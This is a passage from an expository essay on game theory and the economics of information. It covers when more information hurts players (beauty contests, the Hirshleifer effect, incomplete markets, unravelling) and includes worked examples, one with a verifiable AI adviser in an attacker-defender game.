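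Even in such a game, a player may be able to learn something safely. In the inspection game, every profile is efficient because one side can gain only if the other loses, but the inspector is never worse off when only the inspector learns something. The converse allows both players' information to change. For example, when both hear about the scanner, the inspector loses 1/12.

### Why it matters what counts as more information

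All these guarantees use Blackwell's meaning of "more informative", in which the worse signal is a noisy version of the better one. Bertschinger and colleagues instead measure information by a single number, such as how many bits a signal carries about some variable. They find that nearly every game can show a negative value of information, and this covers even zero-sum games because their approach doesn't restrict how the signal may change.

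Their argument is geometric. Let $c$ be a list of the numbers that describe a signal, such as how often it errs in each state. A player's equilibrium payoff $V(c)$ and the amount of information $f(c)$ both depend on this list. If the list changes slightly in the direction $\delta$, the value per unit of information is

$$\frac{\langle \nabla V,\delta\rangle}{\langle \nabla f,\delta\rangle}$$

where the top is the change in payoff and the bottom is the change in information. The gradients $\nabla V$ and $\nabla f$ point in the directions in which payoff and information rise fastest. Unless these directions coincide exactly, some small change raises the payoff while lowering the amount of information. With several numbers to adjust, an exact coincidence would be a fluke.

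The same thing happens to a lone decision-maker. If the bettor at the racetrack swapped a long report on the jockeys' birthdays for the single word "rain", she would receive fewer bits but win more money. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz rejected single-number measures of information for this reason, as Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge. The result is consistent with the zero-sum theorem, because "rain" is not a noisy version of the birthdays. But even in the safest games, players who get more data can be worse off unless the new data include the old.

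Bertschinger and colleagues also let the follower in the manufacturers' game see the leader's output through a noisy channel. A small increase in information could help both firms, hurt both, or help either one at the other's expense, depending on how much noise the channel already had and what kind.

### A wish to coordinate is not enough

Morris and Shin (2002) showed in *Social Value of Public Information* that a more accurate public signal can leave players worse off on average, even when they want to match each other and so may seem to have interests that agree. Their model follows John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a beauty contest in which the judges try to guess which face the other judges will pick.

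A very large number of players each choose a number $a_i$. Each wants her number to be close to an unknown state $\theta$, and also wants to be closer to the other players' numbers than the average player is. Her payoff is

$$u_i=-(1-r)(a_i-\theta)^2-r\,(L_i-\bar L)$$

where $L_i$ is the average squared distance between her number and everyone else's, $\bar L$ is the average of $L_i$ over all players, and $r$, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about the contest. The contest is zero-sum. When we average over all the players, the second term cancels, so what matters for the group is only how close the players get to $\theta$. Morris and Shin accordingly measure welfare by the average of $-(a_i-\theta)^2$.

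A player does best by choosing a mixture of her estimate of the state and her estimate of the average choice $\bar a$:

$$a_i=(1-r)\,E_i[\theta]+r\,E_i[\bar a]$$

She sees a public signal $y$, which everyone sees, and a private signal $x_i$, which only she sees. Each is the state plus independent, normally distributed noise. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. Let $\alpha$ be the precision of the public signal and $\beta$ that of each private signal. Her best estimate of the state is the average of the two signals, weighted by their precision, so $E_i[\theta]=(\alpha y+\beta x_i)/(\alpha+\beta)$.

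Suppose that all the others put a weight $\kappa$ on their private signals and $1-\kappa$ on the public one. The private errors average out, so the average choice is $\kappa\theta+(1-\kappa)y$. Substituting this into her best choice gives

$$a_i=(1-r+r\kappa)\,E_i[\theta]+r(1-\kappa)\,y$$

She therefore puts a weight of $(1-r+r\kappa)\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ on her private signal. In equilibrium this has to equal $\kappa$, since she is in the same position as everyone else. Solving for $\kappa$ gives

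$$\kappa=\frac{(1-r)\beta}{\alpha+(1-r)\beta}$$

The players thus treat their private signals as if these were only $1-r$ times as precise as they are. This is rational, because the public signal is the better guide to what other people will do. But it makes their choices less accurate. Their average squared error is

$$\frac{\alpha+(1-r)^2\beta}{[\alpha+(1-r)\beta]^2}$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\alpha$ shows that a slightly more precise public signal makes the error larger exactly when

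$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}<(2r-1)(1-r)$$

For example, let $r$ be ¾ and let the private signals be eight times as precise as the public one. The most accurate estimate would give the public signal a weight of 1/9, but the players give it 1/3. If each private signal has a precision of 1, the players' average squared error is 1.33, compared with 1 if there were no public signal.

In Morris and Shin's model, better private signals always raise welfare, and better public signals do too if there are no private ones. Their practical concern was official statistics and central bank announcements. They mention that Australia began publishing its trade balance quarterly instead of monthly because noise in the monthly figures was making financial markets too volatile.

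The result also assumes that players reason about each other without limit. A player's estimate of the others' average estimate is closer to the public signal than her own estimate is, and each further step of reasoning about what others think brings it closer still. According to *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, public information always raises welfare in this model if players reason only the few steps that people do in experiments.

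### How often the harm occurs

In *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the paper of the same title, Svensson (2006) argues that the model really favours openness. The harm requires $r$ to be above ½, so that players care more about the contest than about the state. Even then, $(2r-1)(1-r)$ is at most 1/8, when $r$ is ¾, so a small improvement in the public signal can do harm only if the signal is less than an eighth as precise as one individual's private information. Svensson finds this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any private forecaster. He adds that having the public signal is better than having none whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $(2r-1)\beta$, which holds whenever the public signal is as precise as a private one.

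Morris, Shin and Tong, in a paper also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accept these conclusions but point out that $(2r-1)\beta$ is close to $\beta$ when $r$ is close to 1. They also drop the assumption that the errors are independent. If a mistaken belief has spread through the market, the central bank's data may contain the same mistake. In their example the bank has two equally accurate sources, one of which shares an error with the private signals. The variance of the public error is ½ if the bank publishes its best estimate, which combines both sources, and 1 if it ignores the contaminated source. Yet the players' own average squared error is about 0.39 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, so the players do better with the less accurate announcement. This result depends on the numbers chosen; as Svensson notes, if the shared error is half as large in the bank's source,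 it is better to publish the best estimate.

James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, disagree with Svensson. They observe that a central bank also acts on what it knows, for example by setting interest rates, and find that this considerably strengthens the case against disclosure.

Svensson's objection seems decisive for the simple model, in which the public source would have to be very poor to do harm. The objection is weaker when the public source repeats errors that people already share.

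### Whether matching is worth anything to the group

A deeper reason for the harm is that Morris and Shin's players gain nothing as a group from matching each other. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2006) compares how strongly players are drawn towards each other's choices with how strongly a planner would want them to be. The planner can tell the players how to use their signals but can't pool the signals. In Morris and Shin's beauty contest, the strength of this pull is $r$, but the planner would want it to be zero.

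We can see what a difference this makes by changing only the payoffs. Suppose that a player simply loses $(1-r)(a_i-\theta)^2+r(a_i-\bar a)^2$, so that being close to the average is good for her and takes nothing from anyone else. Her best choice is the same as before, and so are all the weights. With $r$ at ¾ and a private precision of 1, the average losses are:

| Precision of public signal | Weight on public signal | Loss in the beauty contest | Loss when matching benefits everyone |
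|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 4/5 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

The players behave identically in the last two columns, so an observer who saw only their behaviour could not tell whether the public signal was hurting them.

Angeletos and Pavan separate the accuracy of information from its commonality, which is how correlated the players' errors are. A better public signal raises both, while a better private signal raises accuracy and lowers commonality. They find that if the players would use their information just as the planner would, better public or private information helps them. If the equilibrium would be efficient with full knowledge but not without it, accuracy still helps, but commonality can hurt when the players are too eager to match, as in the beauty contest. If the equilibrium would be inefficient even with full knowledge,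 greater accuracy can hurt too, since it may bring the players closer to an equilibrium that is bad for them. In a model of investment where each firm's spending raises the others' returns, they find that firms coordinate too little and that better public information always helps.

*Characterizing Social Value of Information* (Ui and Yoshizawa, 2013) gives exact conditions for when information helps in a similar class of games with any number of players. It splits the players' total payoff into a part that depends on how much their actions vary together and a part that depends on how much they vary separately. Better public or private information makes actions vary more together, but it can make them vary less separately. Whether information helps therefore depends on the weights on the two parts, which the paper uses to sort the games into eight types. All information helps in the first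 type and hurts in the opposite type. The beauty contest belongs to a type in which only public information can do harm.

The number of players alone can move a game from one type to another. When two identical firms each choose how much to produce while unsure of demand, better information, public or private, always raises total profits. With three firms, better public information can lower them, and with four or more, better private information can as well. The source of the uncertainty also matters. In a model of voluntary contributions to a public good, information always helps if people are unsure how productive their contributions will be, and always hurts if they are unsure what contributing will cost. Ui and Yoshizawa also correct some claims by Angeletos and Pavan about large markets, showing that better private information can lower total profits there.

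### Knowing the facts but not the other player

Coordination can also put the better-informed player at a disadvantage. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, study a game in which an expert and a novice each decide whether to invest. The state $\theta$ is −1, ¾ or 2, with equal probability (the middle number can be anything between ½ and 1). The expert's payoff comes first:

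| | Novice invests | Novice stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert invests | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| Expert stays out | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

The expert knows the state, while the novice sees only a signal that is either good or bad. The signal is always good when the state is 2, always bad when it is −1, and equally likely to be good or bad when it is ¾.

The expert invests if the state is 2 and stays out if it is −1, whatever the novice does. A novice with a bad signal should stay out, because even if the expert always joined her, investing would earn her ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × ¾ = −5/12 on average. With a good signal she should invest, because even if the expert stayed out in the middle state, she would average ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × (−¼) = 1¼. Since she follows her signal, the expert expects her to join him half the time in the middle state, and he invests because his average payoff, ½ × ¾ + ½ × (−¼) = ¼, is positive.

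The players do equally well in the other two states, but in the middle state the novice averages ½ × ¾ = ⅜ and the expert only ¼, because he sometimes invests alone and she never does. Overall, the expert averages 0.75 and the novice 0.79. He knows everything about the investment, but he can't predict what she will do in the middle state, the only one where he needs to know. She is sure that he will invest whenever she does.

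As Awaya and Krishna point out, this comparison doesn't measure the value of information to either player. Learning the state is very valuable to the expert here. If he knew nothing, he would always invest and average 0.08. But if he saw the novice's crude signal instead of the state, he would invest exactly when she did and average 0.79, slightly more than he gets from knowing the state. He would know less about the investment but more about what she will do.

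The paper proves that the novice can also earn more than the expert when the state can take any value, provided that the state varies widely and her signal switches sharply from bad to good around a point between ½ and 1. If the switch comes below ½, the expert invests more cautiously and earns more than the novice.

### A test for a payoff table

For a game with two players, the theorems give a short procedure.

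1. Draw up one payoff table for each state and add up the payoffs in each cell. If all the cells within a table have the same total, and the players agree on the probabilities, a player who learns something alone cannot lose by it. Her opponent can, and if both learn it, either can.
2. If the totals differ, mark each player's highest payoff in each table. If every table has a cell that contains both players' highest payoffs, telling both players the state creates an equilibrium at least as good for each as any they could reach knowing less. If the news would only narrow down the state, first average the tables over the states that remain possible. Then check whether there are worse equilibria that the players might end up in.
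3. If the game fails both checks, work out the equilibria with and without the information. A wish to match the other player does not settle the matter, because one player may gain by matching at the other's expense.

The inspection game passes at step 1. The card game fails there because its totals differ. It also fails at step 2, because Ann's best outcome is to be right while Ben is wrong, and Ben's best outcome is the reverse. Step 3 gives the loss of $1 each.

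The investment game fails at step 1 and passes at step 2, since both players do best by investing together when the state is ¾ or 2 and by staying out when it is −1. If both knew the state, they would have an equilibrium worth 0.92 to each, more than either gets when only the expert knows it. But both staying out when the state is ¾ is also an equilibrium. If they did that, each would average 0.67, less than either had before the novice learned anything.

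## Check whether early news would destroy a chance to share risk

Ann and Ben lose money because each plays differently once the card is face up. News can also hurt people who aren't trying to outguess anyone, if it reaches them before they make a bargain that depends on not knowing it. Neighbours will insure each other against fire as long as nobody knows whose house will burn. Once everyone knows, those whose houses are safe have no reason to contribute. Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, although Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits Jacques Drèze with noticing it first.

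A payoff table for each state can miss this loss, because a bargain made before the news may not appear in any of the tables. An analyst has to check separately whether the parties face a risk they could still share, and whether the news will arrive before they agree to share it.

### News worth a lot to one person and nothing to everyone

Hirshleifer, in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), imagines a large community of identical people who own corn. Each has 100 units now. Next year each will have 200 if the harvest is good, which has probability 0.6, and 80 if it is bad. Eating $c$ units in a year gives a utility of $\ln c$, and total utility is the sum over the two years. People can also trade claims, which are promises to deliver corn next year only if the harvest turns out a certain way. In equilibrium, a good-year claim costs 0.3 units of present corn and a bad-year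 claim costs 0.5, because corn is scarcer in a bad year. Since everyone is in the same position, nobody trades at these prices, and each person's expected utility is

$$\ln 100+0.6\ln 200+0.4\ln 80=9.5370$$

Now suppose one person secretly learns which harvest is coming. If it is good, he sells his 80 bad-year claims, which only he knows are worthless, for 40 units of present corn and uses that corn to buy 133.3 good-year claims. He will then have 333.3 units next year instead of 200. If the harvest is bad, he sells his good-year claims and buys bad-year ones, which gives him 200 units instead of 80. His expected utility before he hears the news is 10.2100.

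He can do better still by speculating. When he learns that the harvest will be good, he puts everything he owns, worth 200 units of present corn, into good-year claims and then announces the news. The price of a claim rises from 0.3 to 0.5, which raises his wealth to 333.3 units. He can now eat 166.7 units this year and 333.3 next year.

If everyone hears the news at the same time, prices change before anyone can profit. Each person eats their own corn, just as they would have without the news.

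| Who learns the harvest in advance | That person's expected utility |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.5370 |
| One person, who adjusts only what he will eat | 10.2100 |
| One person, who also speculates | 10.8830 |
| Everyone | 9.5370 |

Public news therefore has no value in this example. It also does no harm, because a bad year hits everybody equally, so people have no risk to share. The informed person's profit comes entirely from the people he trades with. Hirshleifer concludes that the community wastes whatever it spends on getting the news early.

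People who disagree may pay for the news anyway. In Hirshleifer's illustration, a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure of his own horse expects to make $90 by betting on it, which is too little to pay for the race alone. But several owners, each just as sure of his own horse, will split the cost and run it.

### Two farmers who hear too soon

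Hirshleifer separately finds that news can have negative value when people who own different things hear it before they can trade. Suppose two farmers live on opposite sides of a valley. Rain will fall on one side or the other, with equal probability. The farmer who gets the rain will harvest 100 sacks of grain, and the other will harvest nothing. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks she ends up with, which makes both farmers risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

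If they agree to share before they know where the rain will fall, each is certain of 50 sacks and has a utility of √50 = 7.07. If they hear an accurate forecast first, the farmer who is going to get the rain has nothing to gain from sharing. Each then has an even chance of 100 sacks or none, so her expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The news lowers each farmer's expected utility by 2.07, even though nobody has deceived anyone.

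A farmer certain to get 25 sacks would also have a utility of 5, so each farmer would give up as many as 25 of her 50 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet until the farmers have signed. Hirshleifer argues that a whole community would likewise pay a well-informed outsider to say nothing before the market opens.

A vaguer forecast does less damage. Suppose the forecast is right with probability $q$, and the farmers can trade claims after hearing it. The valley produces 100 sacks in any case, so a claim to one sack costs exactly the probability that the farmer who sells it will have a crop. The favoured farmer can exchange her uncertain harvest for a sure $100q$ sacks, and the other can get a sure $100(1-q)$. Before the forecast, each has an expected utility of

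$$\tfrac12\sqrt{100q}+\tfrac12\sqrt{100(1-q)}$$

| Probability that the forecast is right | Expected utility of each farmer |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (useless) | 7.07 |
| 3/4 | 6.83 |
| 9/10 | 6.32 |
| 1 | 5.00 |

Here Blackwell's ranking is reversed, with the noisier forecast better for both.

The loss disappears if the farmers share first and hear the forecast afterwards. Hirshleifer thought this order more realistic, since trade and news both go on all the time. Hatchondo quotes a later economist, Marshall, who also concluded that news has no value if people have already insured against its effects and does harm if they have not.

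So the effect matters most where people have had no chance to insure. Hatchondo cites a survey of people whose relatives had a hereditary cancer linked to the gene BRCA1, in which 57 percent turned down a free genetic test. One reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance, though the figure doesn't show how many refused for that reason. He also describes research on two surprise interest-rate cuts by the US Federal Reserve in 2001. Traders exchanged unusual numbers of contracts that depend on interest rates before the Fed's scheduled announcements, but not before the surprise cuts. If some of that trading was insurance, people lost the chance to buy it when the cuts came without warning.

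### When everyone loses

Both farmers in the valley lose by hearing the forecast early. *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* (Schlee 2001) proves that better information makes everyone worse off in any competitive economy of this type that has a "representative agent". An economy has a representative agent when people's combined demand for claims is the same as that of one person who owned everything. The farmers' economy has one because they share the same square-root utility, which makes each farmer's demand proportional to her wealth.

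Hatchondo's summary of Schlee's results gives two further conditions under which better information typically hurts everyone. The first is that there is no aggregate risk, so the total to be shared is the same in every state, as in the valley. The second is that some people are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages. They will insure other people at a fair price, but after the news there is no risk left to insure.

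Schlee also points out that the representative agent doesn't value the news as any real person would. Here, that agent is an imaginary owner of both farms, who would harvest 100 sacks wherever the rain fell and have a utility of 10 with or without a forecast. An economist who measured the forecast's value by this person's welfare would get zero, even though the forecast lowered each real farmer's expected utility from 7.07 to 5.

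### When people can act on the news

So far nobody could use the news to produce more. Hirshleifer changes this by letting each person in his corn example give up one unit now to grow 2½ extra units next year, but only if the harvest is the kind, good or bad, that they chose in advance. At the original prices, extra bad-year corn is worth more, so everyone chooses that. If they all learn that the year will be good, they choose good-year corn instead and each has 202.5 units next year rather than 200, so public news now has a positive value.

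The gain is small, though. Each person's expected utility rises by 0.6 × ln(202.5/200), or about 0.007. Someone who alone knew the harvest would gain about 0.67, roughly ninety times as much, without putting the news to productive use. Even if he knew the year would be good, he would keep investing in bad-year corn, because other people would still pay more for it.

If the people also own different things, this gain has to outweigh the lost insurance. Suppose an early forecast lets the farmer who will get the rain choose a better seed, which multiplies her harvest by $g$. Hearing the forecast before agreeing to share then gives each farmer an expected utility of $5\sqrt g$. The farmers prefer this to sharing without the forecast, which gives each of them 7.07, only if the forecast more than doubles the harvest. They would do best to agree to share, then hear the forecast and then plant, which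 gives each of them $\sqrt{50g}$. This assumes that a farmer who must hand over half her crop will still bother to plant the better seed.

Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, call the gain from better decisions the Blackwell effect and weigh it against the Hirshleifer effect. *The value of information in production economies* (2001) studies risk-averse consumers and risk-neutral producers. More information always helps if they have no market for sharing risk, as in Blackwell's theorem. With such a market, better information may leave everybody worse off or no better off, for a common family of utility functions that includes the square root and the logarithm.

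*Index Insurance, Probabilistic Climate Forecasts, and Production* (Carriquiry and Osgood, 2008) applies this trade-off to farmers who can buy insurance that pays out when rainfall is low. If a forecast appears before the farmers buy, the insurer has to raise the premium whenever drought looks likely. Otherwise, farmers would buy more cover when a drought was forecast and less in other years, and the insurer would lose money. A farmer who can't change her planting is worse off on average, because the higher premium leaves her bearing part of the drought risk. If the forecast is perfect, her income varies as much as if she had no insurance.

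A farmer who has already bought insurance can gain from the same forecast. She can spend more on fertiliser when it predicts rain, knowing she is insured if the rain doesn't come. If she chooses both her insurance and her planting after the forecast, her profit is higher on average but varies more, so whether she gains depends on how much the forecast improves her planting.

A large field experiment confirms that farmers act on forecasts. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 250 Indian villages to be offered a forecast of the monsoon's start, a form of insurance, or neither. The forecast came about 40 days before the rains and predicted an average start date. Farmers who had expected early rains learned that the season would be worse than they thought, and they planted 22 percent less land than similar farmers offered neither forecast nor insurance.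 Those who had expected late rains planted 21 percent more and spent 31 percent more on farming. Across all the forecast villages, food consumption per person rose by 7 percent, and an index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, a small gain that was only just statistically significant.

The villages offered the forecast weren't offered the insurance, so the experiment mainly measures the gain from better decisions. It doesn't show whether a forecast would help farmers who were relying on insurance.

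Better prediction by AI raises the same question for insurers. The Wisconsin School of Business's *The Crystal Ball Paradox* (2026) reports a warning from Justin Sydnor, a professor of risk management and insurance. If a company knew three to six months ahead which houses would burn, it would charge those families the full cost of the fire, and its policies would no longer protect anyone. Sydnor would rather see insurers use technology to prevent losses than to predict them. Early news of a fire might still help a family that could act on it, for example by clearing the brush around the house.

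### When the right contracts don't exist

The two farmers could insure each other completely if they signed in time. People often can't get complete insurance, because no court would enforce the contract or nobody sells the right kind. Economists call markets with these gaps incomplete, and early news can improve the protection people have in them.

In *The Two Faces of Information*, Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021) describe people who each own capital of unknown quality, such as machines, and can't insure against its being bad. They can reduce their risk by selling some of their machines and buying a few of everybody else's, so that good and bad ones average out. This trade stops if the quality of every machine becomes public, because working with someone else's machine involves extra costs, and a buyer will never offer as much as the machine is worth to its owner. But each person can then choose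 how hard to work based on the quality of her own machines, which also steadies her income.

Public news makes them worse off ex ante exactly when their risk aversion is above a certain level (that of the logarithm) and

$$\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}<\lambda\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\varphi}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of labour in production, $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant, and $\varphi$ measures the cost of using other people's machines. The factor $\lambda$ lies between ¾ and 1 and rises with risk aversion. The left side reflects how well people can protect themselves by adjusting how much they work, and the right side reflects how well they can protect themselves by trading machines. For example, if $\alpha$ is ⅔ and $\gamma$ is 2, the left side is ⅓, and public news does harm if $\varphi$ is ¾ or less and helps if $\varphi$ is 1 or more.

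People who are less risk-averse, including our square-root farmers, never lose from public news in this model. This is partly because Gaballo and Ordoñez assume that output rises faster and faster as machines improve, which makes a gamble on quality attractive. They acknowledge that this assumption tends to favour disclosure. They also find that hiding the news isn't enough to produce the best outcome, because people still sell too few machines. Sellers ignore the benefit to buyers, who need a wide selection to spread their risk.

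Gottardi and Rahi (2012), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, show that the effect can depend on *which* fact people learn. In their example, two people face a pair of independent shocks, and whatever one of them loses the other gains. Suppose that each expects an income of 100, that one shock adds or subtracts 20 and that the other adds or subtracts 10. They can trade only two securities. Each pays 2 in one of the four possible states, costs its holder 1 in another and pays nothing in the rest. Both people want their income to stay as close to 100 as possible:

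| What they learn before trading | Income after trading | Average squared distance from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | between 82 and 118 | 140 |
| The large shock | 80 or 120 | 400 |
| The small shock | 90 or 110 | 100 |

If they have no early news about either shock, the two securities let them share most of the large shock but none of the small one. If they learn the size and direction of the small shock early, they lose nothing, because they couldn't have shared it anyway, and they can then share the large shock perfectly. If they learn the large shock instead, they can share the small one perfectly but must bear the large one in full.

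Gottardi and Rahi prove that nearly every economy with sufficiently incomplete markets has some change in information that would benefit everyone and another that would hurt everyone. They also prove that a planner with the same securities and information could always turn a change in information into a Pareto improvement. The harm therefore comes from how market prices respond to the news.

Better information can even make risk sharing possible where it wouldn't otherwise happen. In Hatchondo's model, poor people ought to sell a risky asset to rich people, who can better bear the risk. But a person who finds herself poor suspects that many others are poor too and are selling for that reason, so she concludes that the price is too low and keeps the asset. More precise private signals reduce such disagreements, which can restore the trade. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2020), in *Risk Sharing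 with Private and Public Information*, study insurance contracts that are hard to enforce. They confirm that better news does harm when people receive only private or only public news of their future income. But when people receive both, better public news can improve risk sharing.

### The same loss in a conflict

To apply this to a contest, suppose two sides dispute 100 acres of land. Each is equally likely to be the stronger, and neither knows which is. The stronger side would certainly win a fight, but fighting would do each side damage worth 10 acres. Both have the same square-root utility as the farmers.

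If they fight without knowing who would win, each side has an even chance of ending up with the equivalent of 90 acres or of being 10 acres worse off than if it had nothing. Even if we count losing as no worse than having nothing, a fight gives each side an expected utility of at most ½ × √90 = 4.74. An even split gives each side √50 = 7.07, so both prefer to split the land.

If both sides learn who is stronger before they agree on anything, the stronger side will accept no less than the 90 acres it can get by fighting. The weaker side will accept any offer, because in a fight it would get no land and also bear the losses from fighting. The best settlement for the weaker side is therefore 90 acres to 10. Before the news, each side is equally likely to get either share, so its expected utility is ½ × √90 + ½ × √10 = 6.32. If the stronger side takes all 100 acres, expected utility falls to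 5.

The news lowered each side's expected utility by at least 0.75, but counting fights would not reveal this loss, because nobody fights with or without the news. A sure 40 acres would also give a utility of 6.32, so each side would have given up 10 of its 50 acres to settle before finding out who was stronger, as much as it would have lost by fighting.

The harm is smaller when each side would lose more by fighting, because the stronger side then has less to gain by refusing a generous settlement. If each side lost 50 acres by fighting, the two sides could still agree to the even split after the news. The harm also depends on risk aversion. If both sides valued every acre equally, the news wouldn't hurt them, because each would get 50 acres from the even split and an average of 50 from the 90–10 settlement.

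A bigger difference between the contest and the valley is that the farmers can go to court. In the contest, a side that agreed to an even split and then discovered that it was stronger could break the agreement, fight and end up with 90 acres instead of 50. The split protects the weaker side only if both sides are committed to it, as they might be if they signed a contract before learning which was stronger and someone else would enforce it. Without that commitment, they would have to renegotiate once they found out, so learning early would only speed up a division they would have reached anyway.

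The value of the news also depends on what the two sides would have done without it. If they would have fought, perhaps because each had private reasons to expect victory, learning who is stronger could prevent the fight. In this example, a fight in ignorance is worth at most 4.74 to each side, and even the harshest settlement is worth 5. The announcement therefore leaves each side at least 0.75 worse off if it prevents an even split that would have lasted, but at least 0.26 better off if it prevents a fight.

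## Check whether strength can be proved, and what silence would then reveal

In the contest over the 100 acres, an outsider announced which side was stronger. More often, each side knows its own strength and has to decide whether to show it. If a side can prove its strength, its rivals will also draw conclusions when it doesn't. The strong therefore prove their strength and silence reveals weakness, a process economists call unravelling. An analyst should look out for unravelling whenever the parties gain a new means of proof, such as weapons inspectors or an AI whose reports everyone trusts.

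### How silence comes to mean the worst

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with a seller whose closed box holds between 0 and 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many. He can say nothing, or something vague such as "at least three apples", but he can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples later and hold him to his word.

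Suppose every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and buyers start by paying for 50 apples, the average, when a box has no label. Every seller with more than 50 then does better to label his box. The unlabelled boxes now hold 25 apples on average, so buyers pay for only 25, and sellers with more than 25 label theirs too. The average drops to 12.5, and so on until only an empty box goes without a label. Vague labels don't hide the number either. "At least six apples" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

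Grossman asked whether the law should force sellers to disclose what they know. In his model, a ban on lying is enough, even if the seller has no competitors.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but not falsify them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman withholds nothing. There is also a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom sets it aside because a buyer shown solid evidence would not ignore it. His result requires the buyer to notice when something is missing. If the buyer can take in only a few facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports only the most flattering ones.

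Unravelling costs the apple seller nothing on average. Before he counts his apples, he expects to be paid for 50 with or without labels, because his gains on good boxes would offset his losses on poor ones. In a conflict, the gains and losses need not balance.

### A defender who can prove her strength

*How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies* (Sobel, 1992) models communication between two countries in an arms race. In the model, uncertainty protects weak countries from attack, and strong countries dislike it because it stops them from taking advantage of the weak.

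In the game by Mattsson and colleagues in which an AI makes attacks rarer but more damaging, the harm comes from removing this uncertainty. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Her payoff comes first:

| What the attacker does | If she is strong | If she is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Makes a minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
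| Leaves her alone | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

If the attacker learns nothing, a major attack is worth ½ × (−2) + ½ × 3 = ½ to him, a minor attack is worth 1½, and no attack is worth 1. So he makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether she is strong or weak.

If an AI has accurate information about the defender's strength, can prove it publicly and acts in her interest, it will prove her strength when she is strong, and the attacker will leave her alone. He will conclude that a defender who offers no proof is weak and make a major attack on her.

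| | Defender's average | Attacker's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can prove strength | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| The AI can prove strength | −3.5 | 2.5 | −1 |

A strong defender gains 1 from the AI and a weak one loses 12. The attacker gains 1 in either case, but the defender loses 5.5 on average, so together they are 4.5 worse off on average.

The defender can't avoid this problem by having the AI keep quiet in both states. If the attacker expected it to, he would learn nothing from its silence and make a minor attack. But the AI could then raise a strong defender's payoff from 2 to 3 by proving her strength, so it would speak up, and the attacker knows this. Once he takes silence as a sign of weakness, a strong defender needs the proof even more, because without it she would suffer a major attack and get 0. The AI can't help a weak defender, because silence and the truth both bring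 a major attack.

Before she knows whether she is strong, the defender would give up as much as 5.5 to bind the AI to silence, but if she then learns she is strong, she would want it to speak.

### Disclosing some things and not others

When one side's gain is the other's loss, advice that both sides hear can't shrink their combined payoff, but it may be useless to the side it is meant to help. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, a treasure lies in one of two places, and each player searches one. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Otherwise each gets ½. If an AI told only the defender where to look, she would average ¾, because the attacker would search the wrong place half the time. If the AI told both, they would both search the right place and get ½, the same as they would average with no advice.

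The AI can sometimes do better by disclosing selectively. In a game with four equally likely states, the defender chooses Up or Down while the attacker chooses Left or Right. She gets either 1 or 0, and he gets 1 minus her payoff. The table assumes that players choose at random when they know nothing that would help them choose:

| State | The defender gets 1 if | Her average if the AI discloses nothing | If it discloses everything | If it discloses only A and B |
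|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | she chooses Down | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| B | she chooses Up | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| C | he chooses Right | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| D | he chooses Left | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| All four | | ½ | ½ | ¾ |

Full disclosure helps her in the two states where her choice decides the outcome and hurts her equally in the two where the attacker's does. Selective disclosure keeps the gain and avoids the loss. The attacker can infer from the AI's silence that the state is C or D, but this doesn't help him unless he knows which.

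This silence is credible without any commitment, because in C and D the AI would only hurt the defender by speaking. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) explain the difference in general terms in *From Design to Disclosure*. In the classic models, whenever several types of sender stay silent together, at least one of them would strictly prefer to be told apart, so the group breaks up. The strong defender has that preference when she is grouped with the weak one, but no type has it in C or D.

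Finding a good selective policy can be hard in practice. Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof that computing the best public one is NP-hard even for a restricted class of security games, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

### If proof is impossible, expensive or rare

The loss in the game with the strong and weak defenders depends on three conditions: signals can be verified, the AI cannot commit itself, and the attacker gains by hitting weak defenders harder. Removing any one of these conditions can prevent the loss.

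If nobody could check the AI's claims, it would call every defender strong, since weak and strong defenders both want to be left alone. The attacker would ignore the claim and make a minor attack, and the defender would get 2 as before.

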